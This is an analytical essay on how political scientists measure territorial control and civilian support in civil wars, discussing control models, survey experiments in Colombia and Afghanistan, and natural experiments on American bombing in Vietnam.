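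Government control therefore becomes 1.5 times as likely, relative to rebel control, with every quiet month. If the two start out equally likely, government control is about 130 times as likely after twelve more quiet months. The model would classify a secure rebel stronghold as government-controlled if it was peaceful from the start of the data. Anders expects this kind of error in Colombia, where she thinks the model underestimates how much control the FARC, the main guerrilla group, had in the late 1990s. She suggests entering known strongholds at the start, but that requires the information that the model is meant to replace.

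She checked the Colombian estimates against deforestation. The FARC had limited logging in its strongholds, so forest loss should have risen where the group withdrew after the 2016 peace agreement. In 2016, a shift of a quarter of the scale towards government control was associated with a rise in the predicted chance of deforestation from 5.6 to 9.1 percent. This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence for the estimates, because only 51 cells lost forest that year.

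The cells are also so large that a cell's average is weak evidence of the conditions any one villager faced. Each covers roughly 680 square kilometres, enough for dozens of villages. Kalyvas, in *The Logic of Violence*, writes of maps of control that "the more detailed the map, the messier it looks", and cites a part of El Salvador where neighbouring villages belonged to the government, the guerrillas, both or neither.

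#### Support hidden in the tactics

Anders's theory is that rebels avoid terrorism partly because it alienates civilians whose help they need. This is plausible, but it means that the measure of control partly reflects civilian support. Suppose rebels can move equally freely in two districts, one friendly to them and one hostile. They fight the army in both but plant bombs only in the hostile one. The friendly district then has a higher share of conventional fighting, so the model will tend to assign it more rebel control. A researcher who compared these estimates with a survey would find that support rises with estimated control, even though actual control was the same in both districts.

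Ambushes may also require guides, food and neighbours who keep quiet. Where such help lets rebels hold territory, the estimate of rebel control should rise. But attack records do not show whether the rebels had gained freedom of movement or had only changed their tactics to suit the local people.

### Maps drawn from clashes

Another approach uses the outcomes of individual battles. Anders describes two teams, including one led by Tao that studied Liberia, that read the press reports behind a database of conflict events and recorded who attacked and who held the place afterwards. This method measures something close to control itself and needs no theory of tactics, but it takes an enormous amount of work.

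Researchers who map a battle as a point must still decide how far the winner's control extends. If they draw a circle around a captured town, a 10 km radius gives the winner 314 square kilometres and a 20 km radius gives 1,257. A circle also leaves out mountains and roads, although an army that can drive 20 km along a valley in half an hour may never reach the village on the ridge above it. Anders's distance formula leaves them out too, though it avoids a sharp boundary.

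Places without clashes are again the hardest to measure. To check her estimates for the Boko Haram insurgency in Nigeria, Anders built a second map from event records that noted when one side had captured a place or set up a base. She assumed that the government held any cell with no violence for six months. Based on press accounts, she thinks the second map probably understates what Boko Haram held in 2014. The rank correlation between her estimates and the second map ranged from 0.21 to 0.35 across years, where 1 would mean that both ranked the cells identically. Because the agreement is modest, a finding about control could easily depend on which map a researcher chose.

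Who holds a town after a battle is a fact that does not depend on the residents' opinions, but those opinions can affect where battles happen. If villagers inform on the guerrillas, the army finds them and a clash follows. The army may walk past if the villagers keep quiet, and then there is no clash for reporters to cover. A map of clashes can therefore miss rebels in the places where civilians protect them best.

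### Rule by night and rule without territory

Even a perfect count of soldiers would not settle how to classify a village that has two rulers. The South Vietnamese government used separate codes for hamlets that were secure day and night and hamlets that were secure only by day. On the American questionnaire, advisers could report that the Vietcong were the main authority at night but mostly worked in secret during the day. Advisers also recorded whether the people the Vietcong most wanted to kill, such as local officials, slept at home.

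A single grade of control for each village leaves out when each side is present. Suppose government troops fully control one village by day and the Vietcong fully control it by night, while in another village both sides send occasional patrols at any hour. Both villages might count as evenly contested. But in the first, anyone who openly helps the government in the morning can expect a visit from the Vietcong that night, while in the second, a careful person might avoid both sides for weeks. A researcher who grouped the two villages together could not tell how people respond to either kind of control. Outsiders who visit the first village only in daylight will also tend to see only the government's control.

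Some armed groups have power over people in places where they hold no territory. Jentzsch and Steele define social control as how far an armed group can reach people and draw on what they own. They distinguish it from holding a corridor, such as a drug route, where a group has territory but hardly any people to rule. The Taliban taxed Afghans and helped to settle their disputes before it took over the country in August 2021, and rebels in Nepal ran courts outside the territory they held. After fighting drove many people from the Urabá region of Colombia to the edges of Medellín, the FARC kept in touch with them there. A former commander said, "If you control the population, you have a chance of controlling the territory."

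Social control is often a better concept than troop presence for describing who rules. A map of garrisons would misleadingly show a village as government-controlled if government soldiers were camped outside, even if the Taliban collected its taxes.

Social control is a poor choice of measure for testing whether control causes collaboration. Jentzsch and Steele say that social control depends on civilians' compliance, and the obvious way to measure it is to see who pays taxes and who takes disputes to the group's courts. But paying taxes is also collaboration, so a study that used tax payments to measure both would find a link even if control had no effect on collaboration. Armed presence is a cruder measure, but it doesn't assume how civilians will behave.

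### How errors change the apparent effect

Mistakes in measuring control can make its effect look smaller or larger than it is. Suppose a researcher studies 100 villages under insurgent control and 100 under government control. Residents help the insurgents in 70 of the insurgent-held villages and 30 of the government-held ones, a true difference of 40 percentage points.

Now suppose that a fifth of the villages in each observed category really belong in the other, and that these mistakes are random. The villages that the researcher labels insurgent-held consist of 80 that are and 20 that are not. The share that helps the insurgents is

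0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 30% = 62%

Among the villages labelled government-held, it is

0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 70% = 38%

The measured difference has shrunk from 40 points to 24. In general, random mistakes multiply the true difference by 1 − a − b, where a and b are the shares of villages wrongly placed in each category. Here the multiplier is 0.6, so a researcher who knew the error rates could divide 24 by 0.6 to get the true difference of 40. Adding more villages would not help, because the same share of them would be wrongly placed. With five zones the calculation is more complicated, and the measured difference between two neighbouring zones can be too large or too small.

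Mistakes that depend on civilian support have the opposite effect. Suppose an official again mislabels 20 villages in each direction, but this time because he judges control by what the residents do. The 20 government-held villages he labels insurgent-held all help the insurgents, and none of the 20 insurgent-held villages he labels government-held do.

The insurgent category now contains the 70 helpful villages that belong there, 10 unhelpful ones and the 20 helpful ones that the official added, so 90 percent of its villages help the insurgents, compared with 10 percent in the government category. The difference has doubled to 80 percentage points.

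The same mistakes can create a difference where none exists. If half the villages on each side help the insurgents, control makes no difference to their behaviour, but after the official has moved his 40 villages, the recorded shares are 70 percent and 30 percent.

| True difference | If the mistakes are random | If the mistakes follow support |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 0 points | 40 points |
| 40 points | 24 points | 80 points |

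A researcher who finds a 40-point difference therefore needs to know how the officials graded the villages. If the officials misclassified a fifth of the villages in each category at random, the true difference is about 67 points. If they misclassified the same number because they judged control by who was helping the insurgents, the true difference could be zero.

Researchers studying Vietnam can partly separate control from support because the archives hold the answers to individual questions as well as the final grades. They can build a measure from troops, patrols and physical occupation, leave out the questions about the militia and households with a member in enemy service, and check whether control is still linked to collaboration. Some questions could reflect either control or support. For example, an official may sleep at home because a garrison protects him, or because he trusts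 his neighbours not to tell the Vietcong where he is.

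## Survey experiments on support under armed rule

Even a perfect map of control would not show what residents think of their rulers. Researchers can ask them, but people who fear an armed group may give whatever answer seems safest, so survey responses can reflect fear as well as opinion.

This error can look like an effect of control on support. Suppose 40 percent of people privately prefer the insurgents in each of two villages, one held by the insurgents and the other by the government. In the insurgent village, half of the other 60 percent pretend to prefer the insurgents, so the survey finds 70 percent support. In the government village, half of the insurgents' sympathisers hide their views, so the survey finds 20 percent. The gap is 50 points, although control has not changed anyone's mind.

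A survey can hide real differences in support between areas if people everywhere fear the same side. Matanock and García-Sánchez (2018) noted in *Does Counterinsurgent Success Match Social Support?* that surveys in Afghanistan found more than 90 percent support for the armed forces year after year, at similar rates across the country. In Colombia, almost 70 percent of people said they trusted the military, and support was high even in guerrilla strongholds. Either insurgents need less help from civilians than most theories assume, or many respondents were not saying what they thought.

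A small cue about who is listening may change how people answer a survey. Before Nicaragua's 1990 election, most polls suggested that the former rebel leader who governed the country would win, but he lost. According to the article *How to Distinguish Supporters From Opponents in Counterinsurgency*, the closest forecast came from a poll that used a pen bearing the opposition's initials.

If people dislike falsifying their preferences, as Kuran's model assumes, many should answer honestly when nobody can trace their answers to them. Survey researchers have developed several types of questions intended to provide this anonymity.

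### Hiding an answer in a count

In a list experiment, researchers randomly divide respondents into two groups. One group hears a few harmless statements, and the other hears the same statements plus a sensitive one. Respondents in both groups say how many statements they agree with, but not which ones. Because the division is random, the two groups should agree with the harmless statements about equally often, so the difference between their average counts estimates the share who agree with the sensitive statement.

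Suppose 500 people hear three harmless statements and agree with 1.40 of them on average. Another 500 hear the longer list and agree with 1.75 on average. The estimate is 1.75 − 1.40 = 0.35, or 35 percent, but the researcher does not know which individuals these are.

This privacy makes the estimate much less precise, because people's views on the harmless statements add noise. If the counts have standard deviations of 0.9 in the first group and 1.0 in the second, the standard error is

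√(0.9²/500 + 1.0²/500) = 0.06

The 95 percent margin of error is about 12 points, so true support could plausibly be anywhere from 23 to 47 percent. A direct question asked of 500 people would have a margin of about 4 points, and the list experiment would need roughly 8,000 people to match it. If only 100 of the respondents live under insurgent rule, 50 in each group, the margin for them is 37 points, so with an estimate of 35 percent, true support among them could plausibly be anywhere from zero to 72 percent.

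The method also fails if the sensitive statement changes how people respond to the others, or if people still lie about how many statements they agree with. Someone who agrees with every statement on the longer list, or with none, reveals their view of the sensitive one. Researchers therefore try to choose harmless statements that few people would all accept or all reject, for example by including one that appeals to the left and one that appeals to the right.

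### What Colombians said about the army

In May 2010, when the Colombian government was fighting the FARC, a survey firm interviewed about 1,900 adults face to face in 45 municipalities for Matanock and García-Sánchez. In the experiment, 949 people heard three harmless statements, about a South American central bank, a tax for neighbourhood parks and the influence of conservative ideas. Another 474 heard those three plus a sensitive one, that the military should have more freedom to defend the nation as it saw fit. Of the 949, 474 also answered a direct question about the military, in the same words as the sensitive statement.

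When asked directly, 52.8 percent of respondents supported more freedom for the military, compared with 31.3 percent by the list method. The breakdown by area shows where this gap was largest, though its overall figure for the direct question is slightly different.

| Municipalities | Direct question | List | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 51.9% | 31.3% | 20.5 |
| State-controlled | 53.4% | 36.1% | 17.3 |
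| Paramilitary-controlled | 48.2% | 29.6% | 18.6 |
| Guerrilla-controlled | 54.6% | 4.1% | 50.5 |
| Growing coca | 51.0% | 17.1% | 33.9 |
| Not growing coca | 52.2% | 35.3% | 16.9 |

The list suggests a strong connection between who ruled a place and what people there thought of the army, although the direct answers showed none.

The list estimate of support for the army in guerrilla areas, 4.1 percent, is very uncertain. Less than a tenth of the sample lived there, and the standard error is 13.4 points, so true support could be as high as about 30 percent. The gap between stated support and the list estimate is 33 points larger there than in state-controlled areas, but the published standard errors imply a margin of error of about 32 points. I am fairly confident that people in guerrilla areas exaggerated their support for the army, but less confident that they exaggerated much more than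 people elsewhere did.

People might undercount on longer lists regardless of the topic. To check this, Matanock and García-Sánchez used the same two methods to ask whether violence against the armed forces was justified. Estimated agreement was 8.8 percent from the list and 7.1 percent from the direct question, so there was no sign of a general undercount. The check is weak because an estimate that starts at 7 percent could not fall much.

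The statement's wording also lowers both figures, because someone can trust the army and still oppose giving it more freedom, especially in 2010, when army units had recently killed civilians and falsely presented them as guerrillas. But both groups responded to the same statement, so its wording can't explain the gap between them.

#### Whom people were afraid of

In guerrilla areas, the list experiment found less support for the army than the direct question did. If people there had mainly feared the guerrillas, they would have hidden their support for the army when asked directly, and the list experiment would have found more. More than half were willing to tell a stranger that the army should have a freer hand, even though guerrillas were the dominant power where they lived.

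Matanock and García-Sánchez think that people feared the state. Interviewers had to tell respondents that agencies of the United States government, an ally of the Colombian government, might use the data. The army could still enter guerrilla areas, where it often treated residents as the enemy. One officer recalled telling his soldiers to hate the civilians. The people with the most reason to dislike the army therefore also had the most reason to hide their dislike.

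The group that rules a village is not always the one its people are most careful to please. Their answers in an interview depend on who might hear them and what those listeners could do about it. If a guerrilla-backed village committee had run a survey in the same places, it might have found almost no support for the army.

The experiment doesn't prove that the motive was fear. Colombian television covered the army's successes far more than its abuses, and people may have given the answer that seemed respectable. Every respondent heard about the American connection, so there is no comparison group that thought the survey had a different sponsor. Researchers could test the explanation by randomly varying the sponsor that interviewers name.

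Low support for the army also does not imply high support for the guerrillas. Matanock and García-Sánchez tried to measure support for the FARC with a separate list, but the list failed a test of whether including the sensitive item changed people's answers about the other items. Many people in guerrilla areas may have wanted both sides to leave them alone.

### What Afghans thought of the Taliban's proposals

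An endorsement experiment measures support for an armed group without asking people the sensitive question of what they think of it. Some people are asked their opinion of a policy proposal on its own, and others are asked about the same proposal but told that the group endorses it. If the endorsement makes the proposal more popular, researchers infer that people like the group.

Lyall, Blair and Imai (2013), in *Explaining Support for Combatants during Wartime*, used this method in areas where direct questions could have got people killed. They studied 204 villages in five provinces dominated by Pashtuns, the ethnic group from which the Taliban insurgents drew most of their members. According to a working paper with the same title (Lyall, Imai and Blair 2011), Afghan interviewers questioned 2,754 men in January and February 2011, after the survey firm had negotiated access with elders, militia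 commanders and Taliban leaders. On average, three other people were present at each interview.

One proposal was to reform Afghanistan's prisons by building new ones, offering programmes for inmates and training judges. A third of the men heard it as "a recent proposal", a third as a proposal by the Taliban and a third as a proposal by "foreign forces", meaning the NATO-led International Security Assistance Force (ISAF). Three more proposals dealt with district elections, the election commission and corruption. Both the Taliban and ISAF had publicly backed reforms of all four kinds, so either was a believable source.

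Each man rated the proposals on a five-point scale. The statistical model behind the estimates is, for one proposal,

Pr(answer is l or lower) = Φ(αₗ − β(x + s))

x is how much the man favours reform in general, and s is his support for the group named, which is zero if he heard no name. The cut-off αₗ reflects how popular the proposal is, β reflects how sharply it divides supporters of reform from opponents, and Φ turns the result into a probability. A man with a higher s is less likely to give a low rating. The model combines answers to all four proposals and measures s in standard deviations of x, so it doesn't give a percentage of supporters.

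The method assumes that naming a proposal's backer affects people's answers only through their feelings about that backer. That is questionable for prisons, because respondents might expect a Taliban prison to be different from a NATO one. Using four proposals reduces the problem, but a group's reputation for honesty or harsh justice could affect what people expect from several of them.

#### Harm by each side

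Thirty-seven percent of the men said that foreign forces had harmed them or their families in the previous year, and 33 percent said the Taliban had. Harm included damage to property.

Men who reported harm by ISAF supported ISAF less and the Taliban more. Those who reported harm by the Taliban supported the Taliban only slightly less, and their support for ISAF was no higher. The shift in support towards the rival was 0.42 standard deviations larger for harm by ISAF than for harm by the Taliban, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.03 to 0.81. Lyall and colleagues attribute this difference to a bias towards one's own group. A Pashtun may excuse harm by the Taliban as forced on them by the war, but see harm by foreigners as proof of their character.

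The same act had different effects depending on who did it. Prior loyalties apparently influenced how people judged armed groups even after years of war. If this is right, it is a problem for any theory in which civilians simply respond to whichever group can hurt or protect them.

But the men themselves reported who had harmed them, and their loyalties may have affected their answers. ISAF attributed to the Taliban 89 percent of the incidents that killed or wounded civilians in 2010, while the men blamed ISAF slightly more often than the Taliban. The two sources differ partly because ISAF did not systematically count property damage. Lyall and colleagues add that villagers may blame ISAF for a Taliban bomb because ISAF's presence had attracted it. A man who already disliked foreigners would be more likely to think that way, in which case his attitude would have led him to report harm by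 ISAF. This worry is more serious because recorded attacks near a village had no consistent relationship with its people's attitudes.

Compensation seems to have limited the loss of support. Among men who reported that ISAF had harmed them, the loss almost disappeared if ISAF had approached them afterwards, usually to offer a payment. But ISAF approached only 16 percent of those it had harmed, and it tended to avoid villages where it expected armed resistance. The Taliban approached more than 60 percent of the people they had harmed, offering funeral orations, monthly payments or goods such as kerosene.

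#### Predicting the next attack

Attitudes measured in this way also helped predict violence. Hirose, Imai and Lyall (2017), in *Can Civilian Attitudes Predict Insurgent Violence?*, found that villages more favourable to ISAF later suffered more Taliban attacks. They then extended the estimates to 14,606 unsurveyed villages. Adding attitudes to a standard forecasting model improved its predictions by 20 to 30 percent, with the largest gains for attacks with homemade bombs. The improvement remained after they adjusted for past violence, military bases and development aid.

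Their explanation is that insurgents choose targets and tactics partly based on where people favour the enemy. If they are right, estimates of control based on tactics, such as Anders's, will partly reflect residents' opinions. Support could also affect control even if civilians don't help either side. A village's sympathy for ISAF could draw insurgent attacks that eventually drive ISAF's supporters out.

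A good prediction doesn't prove that attitudes caused the attacks. Foreign troops may have patrolled more often in friendly villages, giving the Taliban more targets there, and a count of nearby bases would only partly measure how often they patrolled.

### Comparing imaginary rulers

The Afghan and Colombian surveys measured support for particular armed groups, whereas a conjoint experiment can show which features of a group make people dislike it. Respondents compare two imaginary groups with randomly chosen features. Because each feature varies independently, a difference in how people judge violent and restrained groups can't be due to the violent ones also providing fewer services.

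*Out-Competing Rivals* (De Bruin, Levy and colleagues, 2025) reports such comparisons by nearly 2,400 people in 54 Colombian municipalities where several armed groups competed. For up to five pairs of groups, respondents said which group was worse and how negatively they viewed each one. The results below come from the study's *Supplementary Appendices*.

| Change in the description of a group | Change in the chance that people judged it worse |
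|---|---|
| Punishes with little violence instead of lots | −13.1 points |
| Provides roads instead of very few services | −10.0 points |
| Provides medicine instead of very few services | −8.2 points |
| Settles disputes instead of providing very few services | −7.1 points |
| Consults local leaders on rules instead of ignoring the community | −6.0 points |
| Makes rules that reflect local traditions instead of ignoring the community | −5.1 points |
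| Has the support of friends and family instead of few people | −1.6 points |
| Is left-wing instead of having no political position | +1.8 points |

Assuming violent and restrained groups appeared equally often, people chose the violent group as the worse one about 57 percent of the time and the restrained group about 43 percent. A group's conduct mattered much more than its politics. The two small effects at the bottom of the table could easily be due to chance, since neither is significant after a strict correction for multiple comparisons.

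Neither the control-first nor the support-first claim alone predicts this pattern. Two groups with equal control could have very different reputations if one builds roads and the other beats people. A group could also start with little sympathy and gain some by behaving well, which could not happen if prewar loyalties were fixed. Control makes it easier to provide services, but some groups in control provide very few.

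The support of friends and family made little difference. This is slightly surprising given the models in which people wait for their neighbours before they act, but those models are about behaviour rather than opinion. A woman might think no better of a group because her cousins back it, but still join once enough of them have.

De Bruin and colleagues expected people who had lived under the FARC to care more about services and fair procedures, since the FARC had provided both in some areas. They found no such difference, even when they used three other measures of past FARC presence, two of them based on Anders's estimates of control. Past rule may have changed what people thought of the FARC without changing what they wanted from a ruler. The measures cover whole municipalities, so they only roughly indicate what any one person experienced.

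The researchers replaced three municipalities and twelve hamlets for security reasons, so the most dangerous places are missing from the study. Respondents also chose the worse of two hypothetical groups, and their answers could not measure obedience. A group that punishes with lots of violence may get a worse reputation but more obedience.

Minatti studied real groups in two Colombian villages that the FARC and its opponents contested. He asked why people in similar places judge the same groups differently, and he argues that legitimacy depends on how armed groups compete with one another as well as on how each treats civilians. The imaginary groups in the conjoint study had no history of fighting over the respondent's village.

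### Tips to the authorities

All these surveys measure attitudes. Tips are probably the best record of behaviour, because informants take a real risk and usually act in secret.

Wright, Condra and colleagues used declassified military records from Afghanistan to study when civilians give tips, in *Civilian Abuse and Wartime Informing*. To separate cause from effect, they used an instrumental variable, an outside factor that affected how much harm insurgents did but should not have affected tips in any other way. They found that when insurgents harmed civilians, civilians gave the security forces more tips.

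This seems to contradict the survey, in which harm by the Taliban did not increase support for ISAF. Lyall and colleagues had argued that private attitudes should predict secret acts such as informing, so by their reasoning the two results should agree.

Both can be correct, though. A man whose brother died in a Taliban bombing may want revenge and still dislike the foreigners who would carry it out. He may also be willing to call the Afghan police but not ISAF, and the survey asked only about foreign forces. The average village in the survey had about 680 people, and interviewers spoke to nine or eighteen men per village. Three informers there would be less than half a percent of the population, so the survey would also probably miss them.

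Records of tips have their own weaknesses. People can inform only if they can reach someone safely, so an army that sets up a post or a telephone line may receive more tips without anyone becoming more willing to help. Some tips are false, and some informants are settling private quarrels. Soldiers may also write down more of what they hear during an operation.

Matanock and García-Sánchez quote an account from Colombia that shows how hard it is to tell why people start to inform. When soldiers moved into an area with close ties to the guerrillas, at first no peasant would talk to them. The soldiers kept patrolling and helped with the harvest, and after a while they began to receive slips of paper with names and the locations of hidden weapons. The informants may have come to trust the soldiers, decided that the army was staying, or been waiting for years for the guerrillas to lose control.

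### Who rules was never assigned at random

These surveys randomized the questions people were asked. Chance decided which Colombians heard the longer list, so the gap between the direct answers and the list results is an effect of how the interviewer asked. Similarly, the Taliban's name changed how Afghans rated a proposal, and a description of violence made Colombians think worse of an imaginary group.

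In Colombia, support for the army, measured by the list method, was 36 percent in state-controlled municipalities and 4 percent in guerrilla-controlled ones. Control was not randomly assigned, so guerrilla rule may have turned people against the army, or the guerrillas may have settled where people already disliked it. Coca could also explain part of the difference, since growers wanted the army to leave their crops alone and guerrillas protected the trade. When Matanock and García-Sánchez accounted for coca and military operations in a regression, guerrilla control was still associated with 43 points less support. Coca is therefore unlikely to explain the whole difference, but the direction of causation remains unknown.

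Matanock and García-Sánchez's most interesting result for the control-first claim comes from municipalities where the army had fought an armed group during the previous year. The list experiment estimated support for the army at 48 percent there, compared with 25 percent elsewhere. When asked directly, about 52 percent of respondents in both groups said they supported it. They suggest that people in contested areas back the side they expect to win. If so, the army's arrival changed private opinion, which Kalyvas's theory does not require. But the same difficulty applies here, because informers affect where clashes happen, and the fighting may have taken place where the army already had supporters.

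In Afghanistan, Lyall and colleagues compared attitudes with ISAF's ratings of control in 21 districts. Support for the Taliban was highest, and support for ISAF lowest, in the districts that ISAF rated as Taliban-controlled, but none of the differences was statistically significant. With so few districts, the study could detect only a very strong relationship. Attitudes also varied so much between villages in the same district that a single rating probably hid much of the variation between them. The result is therefore too weak to count against the claim that control creates support.

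Opinion seems to have followed control in Lashkar Gah, the capital district of Helmand province. Helmand was mostly pro-Taliban, but support for ISAF was high in Lashkar Gah, where an offensive had driven out Taliban fighters a few months earlier. Lyall and colleagues think the offensive was probably the reason. Without a survey from before the offensive, we can't tell whether people there changed their minds, had always been friendlier to ISAF than the rest of the province, or had moved in or out with the fighting.

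Researchers can randomise some of the things that rulers do, but they could not randomise which villages an army occupies. Lyall, Zhou and Imai (2020), in *Can Economic Assistance Shape Combatant Support in Wartime?*, randomly assigned job training and cash among 2,597 young people in Kandahar, in southern Afghanistan, to test whether either changed which side they supported. A trial like this can isolate the effect of a benefit while the same forces control the area.

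## Natural experiments from Vietnam, occupied France and elsewhere

Accidents of war can sometimes approximate random assignment. A computer rounds a village's score up or down, or a boundary between two commands happens to run between similar hamlets, and the people there then live under different conditions. In the best-known natural experiments from Vietnam and France, the accident changed how much force an army used or how it governed, but not who was in control, so these cases bear only indirectly on whether control creates support or support creates control.

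### Three designs and what each one assumes

An instrumental variable, like the one in the Afghan study of tips, must shift the supposed cause and affect the outcome only through that cause. Terrain looks like a good candidate because people's opinions don't affect it.

Suppose insurgents control 80 percent of hill villages and 20 percent of lowland villages, and 55 percent of hill people and 25 percent of lowlanders support them. Support differs by 30 points and control by 60. Dividing 30 by 60 gives 0.5, so control appears to raise support by 50 points.

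But hill people may have old grievances against the capital. If these add 12 points to support in the hills, control accounts for only 18 points of the 30-point gap in support, and its true effect is 18/0.6, or 30 points. In that case terrain fails as an instrument, even though it predates the war, because it affects loyalty directly.

The error grows when the instrument has little effect on control. If the hills raised insurgent control by only 20 points, control would add 6 points to support and the old grievances would still add 12. The researcher would divide the total of 18 by 0.2 and report an effect of 90 points, three times the true effect of 30.

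A regression discontinuity compares cases just on either side of a cut-off, such as a pass mark or a border. It assumes that only the treatment changes abruptly at the cut-off, while everything else that matters changes gradually. For example, two villages a kilometre apart on opposite sides of a border probably have similar soil, religion and politics. The design fails if somebody placed the line to keep something valuable on one side, or if people move across it. Its results apply only to cases near the line.

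In a before-and-after comparison, researchers measure the change in places where something happened and subtract the change in places where it did not. If help for the army rises from 20 to 45 percent in villages it captures and from 20 to 30 percent in villages it doesn't, the estimated effect of capture is 25 − 10, or 15 percentage points. The subtraction removes any lasting difference between the two groups, including old loyalties. But the estimate is valid only if both groups would have changed equally had the army stayed away, which is doubtful if the army attacked where informers had already begun to talk.

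### Bombing and Vietcong control in 1969

Kocher, Pepinsky and Kalyvas, in *Aerial Bombing and Counterinsurgency in the Vietnam War* (2011), studied whether American bombing helped or hurt the South Vietnamese government's control of the countryside. They combined pilots' reports of where bombs fell with monthly ratings of Vietcong military presence for about 10,000 hamlets between July and December 1969. They counted a hamlet as bombed if at least one sortie struck within 2 km of its centre.

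Planners did not choose these places at random. Hamlets under full Vietcong control received about ten times as many strikes as those under full government control. Kocher and colleagues therefore first took hamlets with the same rating in July and compared the December ratings of those bombed in September with those that were not.

| Control in July | Moved towards the government: not bombed | Moved towards the government: bombed | Moved towards the Vietcong: not bombed | Moved towards the Vietcong: bombed |
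|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate government | 12% | 1% | 25% | 36% |
| Contested | 29% | 23% | 17% | 21% |
| Moderate Vietcong | 50% | 39% | 3% | 4% |
| Full Vietcong | 49% | 26% | – | – |

In every row, the government did worse in the bombed hamlets, although the difference among contested hamlets could be due to chance. Only ten hamlets under full government control were bombed, too few to support much of a conclusion.

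This comparison could be misleading because planners may have bombed hamlets that the government was already losing, where the Vietcong would have gained even without the bombing.

#### Earlier control as an instrument

To deal with this, Kocher and colleagues used each hamlet's ratings in July and August as instruments for bombing in September, while holding its September rating constant. Hamlets under strong Vietcong control in the summer were bombed more. The researchers assumed that, among hamlets with the same September rating, earlier ratings were related to control in December only through the bombing they attracted.

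The estimates were positive and statistically strong, but they are too large to believe. They imply that one extra sortie moved a hamlet about 1.4 steps towards the Vietcong on the five-step scale. When the analysis recorded only whether a hamlet had been bombed, the estimated shift was 9.2 steps, though the largest possible move on that scale is four. An ordinary regression on the same data implies that ten sorties moved a contested hamlet by about a fifth of a step.

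The most likely problem is the assumption about earlier ratings. Dell and Querubin (2017), in *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention*, object that an instrument has to be unrelated to initial insurgent activity, which is unlikely when the instrument is an earlier measurement of the outcome. For example, an adviser might have rated two hamlets 3 in September, after one had scored 4 in both July and August and the other had scored 2. Monthly ratings contain mistakes, so the first hamlet probably had more Vietcong in it than its September score suggests. We would expect it to score higher than the second in December even if neither was bombed, and the method would attribute that difference to bombing. The instruments also explained only about 1 percent of the remaining variation in bombing, so a small violation of the assumption could produce a huge error, as in the example of the hills.

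Kocher and colleagues found that their two instruments, the July and August ratings, did not give conflicting results. This is weak reassurance, because both ratings would share the same flaw and could produce the same wrong result.

#### Matching similar hamlets

They also used genetic matching, in which an algorithm searches for the comparison group that most resembles the bombed hamlets. It matched hamlets on who controlled them in July, who controlled the surrounding district, population, wealth, terrain and distance from the border. In the matched sample of 1,273 hamlets, bombing raised by 9 percentage points the chance that a contested hamlet would be under moderate or full Vietcong control in December.

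That is a believable size, but matching can only balance recorded variables. Kocher and colleagues worried most about ground fighting, which could have drawn in aircraft and also affected who ended up in control. They think it is an unlikely explanation because the government was gaining ground overall in late 1969, which would be odd if its ground operations were reducing its control. Still, those operations may have gone badly in the places where troops called for air support. The study gives good reason to doubt that bombing helped the government, but it does not establish how much harm bombing did.

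### A rounding rule that decided where bombs fell

Dell and Querubin found a better natural experiment in the way a computer graded the hamlets. It combined answers to 169 questions into nineteen scores between 1 and 5, rounded each score to a whole number, and combined the rounded scores into the single grade that planners saw. A score of 4.4999 became a 4 and a score of 4.5001 became a 5, so two nearly identical hamlets could receive different grades. People in the field could not easily have manipulated the grades, because the formulas were secret and the computer never printed the unrounded scores. Dell and Querubin reconstructed those scores using uncatalogued papers at Fort McNair, an army post in Washington.

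Air planners considered the grade among several factors. Scoring just below a threshold raised the share of months with air or artillery strikes near a hamlet's homes by 5.4 percentage points in the next quarter, compared with an average of 28 percent.

The design is a regression discontinuity that uses falling just below the threshold as an instrument for bombing. The published estimates imply that hamlets just below it were about 3.6 points less likely to belong to a "high security" group in the next quarter. Dividing this by the 5.4-point difference in bombing gives 0.67, the estimated effect of going from no months with strikes to strikes every month. Hamlets had strikes in 28 percent of months on average, and multiplying 0.67 by that share gives the reported result that average bombing made a hamlet 19 points less likely to be secure.

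Several checks support the design. Hamlets on either side of a threshold had similar histories of Vietcong attacks and bombing. In 1969 the computer calculated grades that planners never received, and these had no effect on later bombing. The grade also had no immediate effect on where American or South Vietnamese ground troops operated, which addresses the main worry about the earlier study.

#### What bombing changed

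Each effect in the table is the difference between a hamlet with no strikes from its grading to the American withdrawal and one struck in 26 percent of those months, which was the average.

| Outcome | Effect of average bombing |
|---|---|
| Vietcong guerrilla squad active in the village | +27 points |
| Vietcong political organisation active | +25 points |
| Vietcong extorted money or goods from residents | +23 points |
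| Armed Vietcong present in the hamlet | +15 points |
| Vietcong attacked local forces, officials or civilians | +9 points |
| Households that took part in Vietcong political activities | about +4 points |
| Government collected taxes systematically | −25 points |
| All posts on the village committee filled | −21 points |
| Access to primary school | −16 points |
| Residents who took part in non-communist civic groups | −13 points |

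These figures are less precise than they look, because they scale up a small accidental difference in bombing. Bombing lowered the combined measure of security by an estimated 17 points in the long run, with a 95 percent interval from about 4 to 29.

The outcomes also measure different things. Armed presence and extortion show what the Vietcong could do in a place, regardless of what its residents wanted. The village guerrilla squads are better evidence of collaboration because their members were local, but a squad needed only a handful of recruits. The share of households taking part in Vietcong activities comes closest to measuring what ordinary residents did, and it rose much less.

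About four-fifths of the hamlets in the sample were near one of the top two thresholds, so the results mostly describe places where the government was fairly strong. They also cover only bombing that depended on a hamlet's grade. Where planners had good intelligence about a target, they would have bombed it whatever its grade, and the study can't show the effects of that bombing.

Migration seems an unlikely explanation. Dell and Querubin found that bombing had no statistically significant effect on hamlets' population growth, although some American strategists had hoped it would drive peasants into cities.

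#### Anger or a missing government

Walt Rostow, the national security adviser, wanted to convince peasants that the government was "the wave of the future". This strategy relied on people helping the side they expected to win, one of Kalyvas's seven paths from control to collaboration. It failed in the hamlets near the thresholds, where people took less part in non-communist organisations and the Vietcong became more active.

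Kalyvas's theory is consistent with this result, and he co-wrote the earlier study. Bombing that kills whoever is nearby gives nobody a reason to stop helping the Vietcong, since people who never helped them are in just as much danger. A government also cannot use aircraft to register households, protect informers or identify who carries rice into the forest at night.

Dell and Querubin think anger at the bombing probably drove much of the effect. They cite interviews with 2,400 Vietcong prisoners and defectors, in which volunteers reported grievances against the government more often than draftees did. Poverty is a less likely motive, because the economic damage appeared later and was weaker than the loss of security.

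If they are right, bombing changed people's sympathies, and those sympathies helped the Vietcong gain control. But bombing also closed schools and left village posts empty. Residents may have stopped cooperating with the government because it was less present in their villages, even if their opinions stayed the same. The rounding accident provides fairly convincing evidence about the effects of bombing, but it can't separate the control-first explanation from the support-first one because it changed sympathies and the government's presence at the same time.

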